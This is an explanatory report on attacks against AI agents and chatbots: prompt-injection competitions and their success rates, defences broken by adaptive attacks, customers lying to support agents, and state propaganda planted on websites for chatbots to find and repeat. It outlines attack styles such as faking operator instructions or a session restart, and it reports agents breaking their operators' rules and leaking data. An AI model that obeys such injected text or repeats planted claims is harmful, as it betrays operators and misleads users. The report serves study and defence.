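Two news searches found no other case in which a state-linked or political group claimed to have hijacked a company's agent, though they could easily have missed a boast on Telegram or an article in Persian or Russian. The searches did find ordinary website defacements, such as one in July 2026. *Multiple US Army websites defaced by hackers critical of Trump* (Collins, 2026) reports that the hackers posted pro-Kurdish material and messages attacking President Trump.

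Even so, the lack of claims is some evidence that publicity-seeking groups have rarely managed such a hijacking, because these groups publicize their successes and overstate even failed attacks. It is much weaker evidence about theft, because spies would keep it quiet.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, because a detailed report can help other attackers copy the method and help customers sue. When Salesloft announced a "security issue" in Drift on 20 August 2025, it told customers to reconnect the software but did not mention the token theft. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them, The Hacker News (2025) reported. That is about 3% of the organisations Google considered potentially affected, although some of the others may have lost nothing. Salesloft had still not explained how the intruder got into its code account, according to CyberScoop.

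Some attacks may escape notice because the agent uses access the company gave it, so a thief's request to change an address can leave the same database entry as a customer's. Bug bounties also leave the public record incomplete. De Ceukelaire's article describes flaws in several customer service systems without naming the companies.

News reports also describe attacks that never happened. In 2025, the security company Trend Micro published a scenario in which attackers used a chatbot to break into FinOptiCorp, a fictitious company. Underhill (2025), in *AI Chatbots Exploited as Covert Gateways to Enterprise Systems*, described the scenario as a real campaign, first detected in mid-September.

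## Experiments on how often agents can be manipulated

Experiments can show how often attacks work because researchers track every attempt, whereas incident reports rarely mention the attacks that failed. Researchers build an agent with invented customers and records, let people or programs attack it, and count how often it breaks one of its operator's written rules. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate.

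### A public competition with 1.8 million attempts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition sponsored by AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios from areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. The agents had simulated tools and explicit rules, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. Automated judges scored the attacks, and experts from the UK institute and its American counterpart settled appeals.

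Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to manipulate the agents. More than 62,000 of these attempts, or roughly 3.4%, got an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants eventually succeeded against every model in every scenario.

The organisers also compared two routes of attack, this time counting user sessions, which could evidently include several attempts. Direct attacks, which participants typed into the chat, succeeded in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect attacks, which they hid in material the agent would read, succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8% respectively. Participants chose their own methods, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people who used each route. Still, it suggests that a support agent that reads incoming email is more exposed than one that only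 chats.

Many successful attacks were disguised as new instructions from the operator, imitated the model's own reasoning so that the request seemed already approved, or made it appear that the session had restarted under different rules. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on the others too, so an attacker can develop one on a single company's model and reuse it against another's.

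The researchers then replayed 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. One query was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough in nearly all of them for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker starting without tested attacks would succeed less often. More capable models were not consistently harder to manipulate.

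### Published defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong if its developers test it only against a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks tailored to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated search, a language model trained to write attacks, and an online contest with more than 500 participants. For most of the defences, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

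| Type of defence | How it works | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Filters (four products) | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% for one, above 90% for three |
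| Hidden test (MELON) | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded against the prompting defences as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Training on known attacks taught the model to resist them, but new attacks still succeeded.

Many of the texts that got past filters looked like routine office instructions, such as a note that a new company policy required deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch such a note would also block honest messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be the majority.

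The researchers gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and, in attacks on filters, let the search program see how confident each filter was. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all and did not measure the cost. A support agent that reveals nothing about its filters and ends suspicious conversations early would be harder to attack. On a selected set of tests, the human contestants together beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

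### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance *p*, whatever happened in the others. One attempt then fails with chance 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance is about 50% after 69 attempts and above 99% after 500.

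| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Even if a developer truthfully reports that a model resists 99% of attacks, a patient attacker will probably get through if nobody limits the number of attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, however, and the formula often overestimates the success rate. In Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

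The likely reason is that an average hides large differences between targets. For example, an agent might handle 100 kinds of request, of which ten have a weakness that each attempt exploits 10% of the time and the other 90 have none. The average success rate is then 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on one kind, picked at random, has only a 10% chance of success, because the pick is probably one of the 90. Spreading the 100 attempts across all the kinds, one each, raises the chance to 65%.

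Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each refusal. Some weaknesses, like the missing check at Meta, are faults in ordinary code that let the same request through every time.

Limits on attempts help, but how much depends on what the company counts. With *p* at 1%, a cap of five attempts holds the chance of success to about 5%. If the cap applies to each sender, an attacker with 100 false identities gets 500 attempts and is almost sure to succeed. False identities don't get around a cap on attempts against each account. But an attacker who doesn't care which account they take over can make five attempts on each of 100 accounts, and a vandal can use up an account's quota to keep its real owner from getting help.

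### Newer models

Gray Swan has repeated its competition with newer models and with indirect attacks only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a round in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

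Successes accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants as a group did not run out of ideas, which makes it less likely that attackers will soon exhaust a model's weaknesses. The total combines many people and scenarios, though, so it doesn't show that attempts on a single target were independent.

AI companies publish results in system cards, the reports on safety testing that accompany a new model. These show that the setting can matter as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts to manipulate Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

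Results improved during 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in one Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents do, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it covered.

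OpenAI separates direct attacks from indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker and 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* on a small news site, reported October 2026 figures of 0.01% and 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.87% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

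AI developers choose which of their own results to publish and have an incentive to make their models look secure, while security companies have an incentive to show that models are vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Improvement between model versions on the same test is better evidence than either side's general claims.

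### Customer service tasks

Most of these tests involve an agent that works for an honest user and reads a stranger's text during the task. In customer service, the attacker may be the customer, who can just tell the agent a plausible story.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an agent could be manipulated in a simulated shop. The agent had 33 tools and a written policy. In 17 situations, a simulated customer played by GPT-5.6 Sol tried to obtain something the policy forbade, such as a refund sent as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. The customer could not see the policy. When the agent refused, the customer changed tactics, for instance by claiming urgency or saying that another employee had already agreed.

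The researchers also ran a version in which the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation.

| Model | Failure rate | Failure rate after an honest request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 64% |

Not all of these failures were successful thefts, because a test also counted as a failure if the agent resisted the trick but then did not complete a legitimate request that the customer made at the end. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol's 36% is far above the 0.05% that OpenAI measured for direct attacks. The two tests measure different abilities, since OpenAI's attacker tried to make the model disregard its instructions, while a persuasive customer tries to convince it that the instructions have been met. Anthropic's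 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar split. It describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an external test of indirect injection, but also reports that the model accepts claims of authorization that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

The failure rate was much higher when the attack followed an honest request. It stayed at about 51% even when the researchers sent two of the models the full policy again just before the attack.

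Banking agents did no better in a smaller test, *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026), which ran 107 fraud attempts against each of four models staffing a simulated bank's support desk. The models handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of the attempts safely. Under the strictest requirements, an agent that refused the fraud could still fail by leaking a customer's details or by giving the wrong reason when it passed a case to a human. Each model faced each attack only once, and a language model judged the transcripts without checking which transactions had gone through. With so few trials, the best model's score could easily be nine percentage points too high or too low.

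The hardest cases involved money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. No model handled more than two of the nine cases safely. Pai and Xian sum up the problem as "authentication is not authorization", meaning that a customer can prove their identity and still ask for something the bank should refuse. Whether a request is safe can also depend on what the customer said earlier. A transfer between a customer's own accounts is normally fine, but not after the customer has mentioned that the money belongs to someone else.

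Agents also had trouble finding the right rule. One model's safe share fell from 64.5% to 51.0% when it had to search the bank's 698 internal documents itself instead of receiving the relevant ones.

A company can't judge an agent's security by how well it serves honest customers. The *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) compared customer service agents that completed ordinary requests about equally well, and found that direct attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. An agent's refusal rate is also an unreliable guide to its security. Direct attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded only 31.2% of the time although the model rarely refused, so many attacks must have failed for other reasons, perhaps because the model made mistakes in carrying out the task.

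### Keeping untrusted text away from actions

Training and filtering are meant to lower *p*. Another approach limits what a manipulated model can do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. The other reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but has no tools and can only pass back pieces of information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary code then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks every tool call against the operator's rules.

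With CaMeL, hidden text in an email can still corrupt a piece of information, but it can't add a step to the agent's plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts the software an agent can reach. If the sandbox permits email, hidden instructions can still make the agent send out confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL's code can block that message if the data is marked confidential or the address came from an untrusted page. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

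These designs take effort because somebody has to write the rules, and they are less flexible because a task is hard to plan in advance if the next step depends on what a document contains. CaMeL's plans also use a restricted form of the Python programming language, whose features make it difficult to prove that information can't leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends a purpose-built language instead.

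CaMeL has a more basic limitation in customer service, because it treats the user as trusted. That suits an assistant that reads its owner's email. But when a stranger asks a support agent to change someone else's account, the request itself contains the forbidden step, so the plan will include it.

### What an authorization check changes

An authorization check addresses the stranger's request because it relies on facts the customer can't invent rather than on the conversation. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker persuades the model to request a forbidden action, and *q* the chance that the software then carries it out. Each attempt succeeds with chance *p* × *q*. Without a check, *q* is 1, so the chance of success is *p*. With a correct check, *q* is 0, so every attempt fails, however high *p* is and however many times the attacker tries.

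This holds only for the action the check guards, not for what the agent writes, and only if the rule is right.

Coded checks can't enforce a rule that depends on something the database doesn't record. They can verify that a refund goes to the card that paid for the order, but not that a parcel arrived broken or that a customer is acting under a fraudster's instructions. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested Tool-Guard, a set of coded checks written from the shop's policy. It reduced the average failure rate only from 39% to 31%, partly because the checks couldn't detect violations that were evident only in the conversation. For Opus 4.8 the rate fell by just 1.5 points, perhaps because that model already avoided most of the mistakes that code could catch.

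In another test, a second language model read the whole conversation before approving each change. This reduced the failure rate slightly further, to 30%, but interfered more with legitimate requests. A combined score credits an agent for refusing attacks only to the extent that it can also complete similar legitimate requests. The coded checks raised this score by 8.6 points on average, and the model-based checker raised it by 2.0. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model-based checker scored worse than no defence.

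So coded checks don't have to make an agent less useful when the rules are clear. In that test, the software also gave the agent the reason an action was blocked and what it could do instead. The checks cause more trouble for customers with unusual problems, such as owners who have lost access to their registered mailbox. The company has to offer them a slower route, such as an identity check by an employee, and attackers can target that route too.

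### What the tests leave out

A risk estimate needs both the success rate of attacks and the number of people who will try them, and no experiment measures the second. Competitors attack for prize money, and simulated customers pursue whatever goal the researchers assign. Researchers recruited no hacktivists or intelligence officers for these tests, so the results can't show whether such people would attack a support agent rather than use a stolen password, or what they would do with the access.

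The tests make attacks easier than they would be in real deployments in some ways and harder in others. In the 2026 competition, participants could see the conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Real attackers, however, can continue a conversation for as long as the company allows, and they may encounter an older, cheaper model than the ones researchers test.

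For customer service, the largest gap in these experiments is that most don't test the software around the model. Hashemi Rad and colleagues, for example, assumed that the shop's tools and database worked correctly. A model could pass all of these tests and still hand over Instagram accounts if it relied on a broken email check. Companies can look for such faults only by testing the complete system they run.

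In a new contest, Gray Swan is offering large prizes over three weeks for indirect attacks on agents in the software their makers ship, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection, a co-sponsor, considers it the most realistic challenge of its kind so far. The attacks use hidden instructions, so the contest won't measure how often a customer can succeed by lying in the chat.

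## Audits of chatbots that repeat state propaganda

Authorization checks that keep an agent from giving away an account don't stop a chatbot from repeating a false article it has just read. A publisher working for a state can therefore reach people through a chatbot it does not control. Since 2025, several groups have measured the problem by asking public chatbots about known false claims and pro-Russian themes. Their results range from 5% to about a third of answers, largely because the groups asked different questions and counted different things.

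### How a planted page gets into an answer

A chatbot that searches the web bases its answers partly on the pages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *AI Manipulation* (2026), Carl Miller of the British think tank Demos calls planting pages for chatbots to find "RAG poisoning".

The publisher's pages first have to be open to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. Website owners can publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the pages crawlers may visit. Many news organisations block AI crawlers, as Johnson (2026) notes in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, but propagandists let them in. Miller's team audited the pages of one Russian operation and found that 98% gave AI crawlers unlimited access to their text. A false story may therefore be easier for a chatbot to read than a newspaper's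 refutation of it.

The pages must also rank high in search results, which is easiest on topics that few others have covered. Researchers call such a gap in coverage a "data void". Reputable outlets publish many articles about the war in Ukraine but rarely cover an invented incident, so a search for one may return only the sites that spread it.

Planted pages can also affect a model through its training data, which developers collect from the web in bulk. A chatbot that searches the web can use a new page in an answer as soon as a search engine lists it, and its developer can stop this by blocking the site. Pages collected as training data affect only models trained later. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, explains that a developer cannot remove the effect without an expensive retraining.

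### The Pravda network

Much of this research concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites named after the Russian word for "truth". They look like independent news outlets but only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages.

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) summarizes these findings. The content clearly serves Russia, but the findings include no evidence that a state agency ordered or paid for it.

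NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted about 150 websites in early 2025. A later audit, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), put the number at nearly 300, with 6.3 million articles published in 2025. Few people read the sites directly, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably meant for AI systems rather than human readers and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Low traffic alone is weak evidence for this, since an unsuccessful propaganda site would also have few readers. Other Russian propagandists have stated the aim openly. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's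 *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents about Russian fake think tanks and copies of reference websites.

A chatbot that avoids the Pravda network's own domains may still pick up its claims from other websites, such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors repeatedly cited Pravda sites as sources.

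### Three audits from 2025

In March 2025, NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim, its analysts used an "innocent" prompt asking whether it was true, a "leading" prompt assuming that it was, and a "malign" prompt intended to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. In 56 answers (12%), the chatbot linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

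For example, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Zelensky had not banned the app, which was never available in Ukraine, but six of the chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less repetition. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each one four times per chatbot in each city, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Pravda sites appeared as sources in 34 answers (8%), but only four used the link to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation. About ten treated the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

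The study is smaller than the figure of 416 suggests. Three of the chatbots gave nearly the same answer each time, so repeating the questions added little information. The results depend mainly on 52 combinations of chatbot and question.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, measured how often ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited Russian state-linked sources when researchers asked them about the war in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Such sources appeared in 18% of 300 responses. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two of the links led to Pravda sites.

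### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, each in innocent, leading and malign wording | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions: five adapted from NewsGuard, five on obscure claims, three on widely debunked ones | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions about the war, in neutral, biased and malicious wording | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |

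A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malign, testing whether a propagandist could make a chatbot write false stories. NewsGuard's overall rate therefore does not show how often a chatbot would mislead an ordinary user. Leading questions also affect the results. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky banned Truth Social. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study by Alyukov and colleagues, shows that asking "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" produced no Pravda links.

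NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim and merely urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of confusing repeated claims with claims the chatbot had flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules don't quite support that accusation, because they count an answer that labels a claim as misinformation as a debunk. The disputed answers fall in between, such as one saying that Zelensky "reportedly" banned the app. A hurried reader could easily take that as confirmation, so NewsGuard's rule is defensible, but it produces a higher count of misinformation.

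The two studies' results differ much less on links. Pravda sites appeared in 12% of the answers NewsGuard collected and 8% of those in the later study. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found almost no Pravda links, probably because it asked about broad subjects such as peace talks and refugees, which many reputable sources cover. Its 18% figure also includes answers that cited a Russian source without endorsing its claims.

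Timing may also explain part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test about six weeks after NewsGuard's report received wide attention. By then, chatbots could find articles debunking the same claims, and AI companies had had time to block some sites.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids, rather than grooming, explain the Pravda links. All 34 answers with such links came from narrow questions, and none from questions about the three widely debunked claims. The network also republishes pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, which they take as a sign that it does not target voids. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without targeting them, so the two explanations are compatible. The distinction matters mainly for the remedy. Blocking the network helps if its sites are the problem, but other poor sources may take their place unless someone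 publishes reliable information on neglected topics.

### Tests in 2026

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false news claims of all kinds, not only state propaganda. Ten chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to developers letting chatbots search the web and making them decline fewer questions. In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

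In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude on ten pro-Kremlin and ten pro-Iranian claims that had spread since January. With innocent and leading prompts, it repeated the pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers and the pro-Iranian ones in four of 20. In one answer, it cited a Pravda site to confirm a fabricated report that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had deserted. Claude had done better in earlier audits, and NewsGuard presented the result as a sharp decline. But with three failures in 20, the true rate for the pro-Kremlin claims could plausibly be between 3% and 38%.

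Demos tested models from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral on 50 claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. Both the EU and the US have sanctioned the foundation. Of 3,000 answers in English, French and German, 16.6% treated its claims as legitimate or endorsed them, and 52% rejected or debunked them. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions.

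One model, GPT-4.1 mini, cited the group as evidence that Ukraine was processing soldiers' bodies into meat. OpenAI says it has retired this small model and had offered it only to developers. Mistral also objected that Demos had tested its raw model and not its finished assistant. These objections limit what the study shows about today's consumer chatbots, but they matter less for companies that build their own agents on cheap models and give them web search.

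The most recent test covered 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The public broadcaster NPR, which ran the test with NewsGuard researchers, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that chatbots did "surprisingly well", but it was more cautious about some of the AI summaries that search engines display above their results.

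Models do even better when they answer from memory on familiar themes. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web access on 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Claude Fable 5 came first with a score of 95.2, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. A Claude model graded the answers, which may have favoured Claude models, though disinformation experts validated the grading. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the best model from 2024 scored 73.1, which would put it in the bottom third of the 2026 models.

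The results of this benchmark and the tests with live search probably differ because of when the false stories appeared. A model can learn in training that stories about American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine are propaganda, but its answer about a fake news report published last week, after its training ended, depends on the pages it finds.

### Evidence of effects through training

DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. The archive held 37 articles from the main English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab says such content will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own tests give reason for doubt. The articles are also a small share of the archive, which has roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, and developers filter those pages.

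Its researchers also gave a Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a 2023 article about biological laboratories by the Russian broadcaster RT, and the model completed it almost word for word. They could not get it to reproduce anything from the fake news site of another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether the Pravda network has influenced any model through its training data.

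The evidence that ordinary state media influences language models is stronger. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched the Chinese-language part of a public training collection and found that 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched Chinese state-coordinated media. They then trained an open model on additional state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

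Waight and colleagues also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know why the answers were paired rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of cases. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so attributing this difference to that data is an inference, though the experiment makes it plausible. A government with firm control over its national press may therefore influence models without planting material in their training data.

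Developers can filter propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses views that differ from the state's.

### Fake local news sites in 14 American states

In October 2026, the Israeli security firm VisionHeight described a network of fake local news outlets with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". The firm first reported 37 websites in six states, then expanded its findings to at least 14 states and 460 pages. The sites cited one another and were set up to allow the crawlers of major US AI companies.

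The sites' text was plainly not written for human readers. Johnson reports that they repeated sentences like "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, changing only the political issue. This suits searches for a direct answer to a question such as which candidate is better on housing. The sites covered US House races in at least seven states, as well as judicial and local contests, where a chatbot may find little other information. Some voters do ask chatbots for this kind of advice. The New Republic described a Californian who uploaded his ballot, which listed 61 candidates for governor, and asked Claude which ones fitted his values.

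VisionHeight did not identify who built the sites. A foreign government or a domestic political group could have done it. VisionHeight's researchers confirmed at least one case in which the AI search engine Perplexity listed the "Tarheel State Report" as the first source for an answer. This shows that the method can work, but not that it reached many voters.

### From exposure to belief

All these audits measure what a chatbot writes when a researcher asks about a chosen subject. Estimating how many people receive propaganda this way would also require knowing how often real users ask such questions, which AI companies have not published. Alyukov and colleagues expect such exposure to be rare, since a user must ask a very specific question on a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. With hundreds of millions of users, even a low rate could expose many people.

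None of the audits tested whether an answer changed anyone's mind. People who ask why Zelensky banned Truth Social presumably already think he did, so an answer that repeats the claim may confirm their belief without creating it. That is still harmful, because an accurate answer could have corrected them.

404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* reports research suggesting that chatbots could persuade voters to switch candidates, possibly with false information. This makes it more plausible that propaganda repeated by chatbots could influence voters. But a chatbot that argues for a candidate is likely to have more influence than one that passes on a planted claim in a single answer.

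Overstating the effect also does harm. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and Dougan's boast fits that pattern. Publicity may also help the Pravda network directly. Marc Faddoul, who heads the auditing group AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the sites can push them higher in search results, where chatbots are more likely to find them.

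## What AI companies report about state-linked users

People who work for governments also use their own accounts on commercial chatbots and coding agents to write propaganda, break into networks and sort through stolen or intercepted data. OpenAI has published case studies of such users since 2024, and Anthropic since 2025. These case studies are the best public evidence of how states use AI for this work, but the companies choose which cases to publish and how much to reveal about each.

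### How the companies find them

An AI company can see what a user types, what the model writes back, and where the user seems to connect from. Investigators may still need a clue from elsewhere to know which accounts to examine. In one Russian case, they started from traces that Meta had listed in a threat report, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024). OpenAI investigators Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang said at a company event that they also use AI agents to look for suspicious patterns.

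Operators sometimes reveal their origin through their wording. In 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation built around an invented think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its material called Germany's "traffic light" coalition "svetofor", the Slavic word for traffic light. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use that word, so OpenAI concluded that the text was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

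State-linked operators reveal the most when they use chatbots for office work. They ask for help writing or polishing reports to their superiors, and the requests describe campaigns that investigators might never have connected to them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators whose work reports revealed their security precautions. Russian operatives made the same mistake on a larger scale.

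### A false think tank in Latin America

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned.

OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. The center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Researchers in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports for it, apparently without knowing that Russians ran it. OpenAI inferred that the operatives controlled the center because their memos discussed wage scales and decisions to hire and fire, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists,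 think tanks to influence Western media*.

The Burke Institute was a much cruder front than the Social Research Center. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute's website listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the academic work on the site appeared to be copied. The Social Research Center published mostly original work by real people. This is harder to expose, because a suspicious reader who contacted one of the researchers would have found someone who believed the job was genuine.

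Dark Clark mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though it also meddled in Argentine and Bolivian politics. Its operatives used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied.

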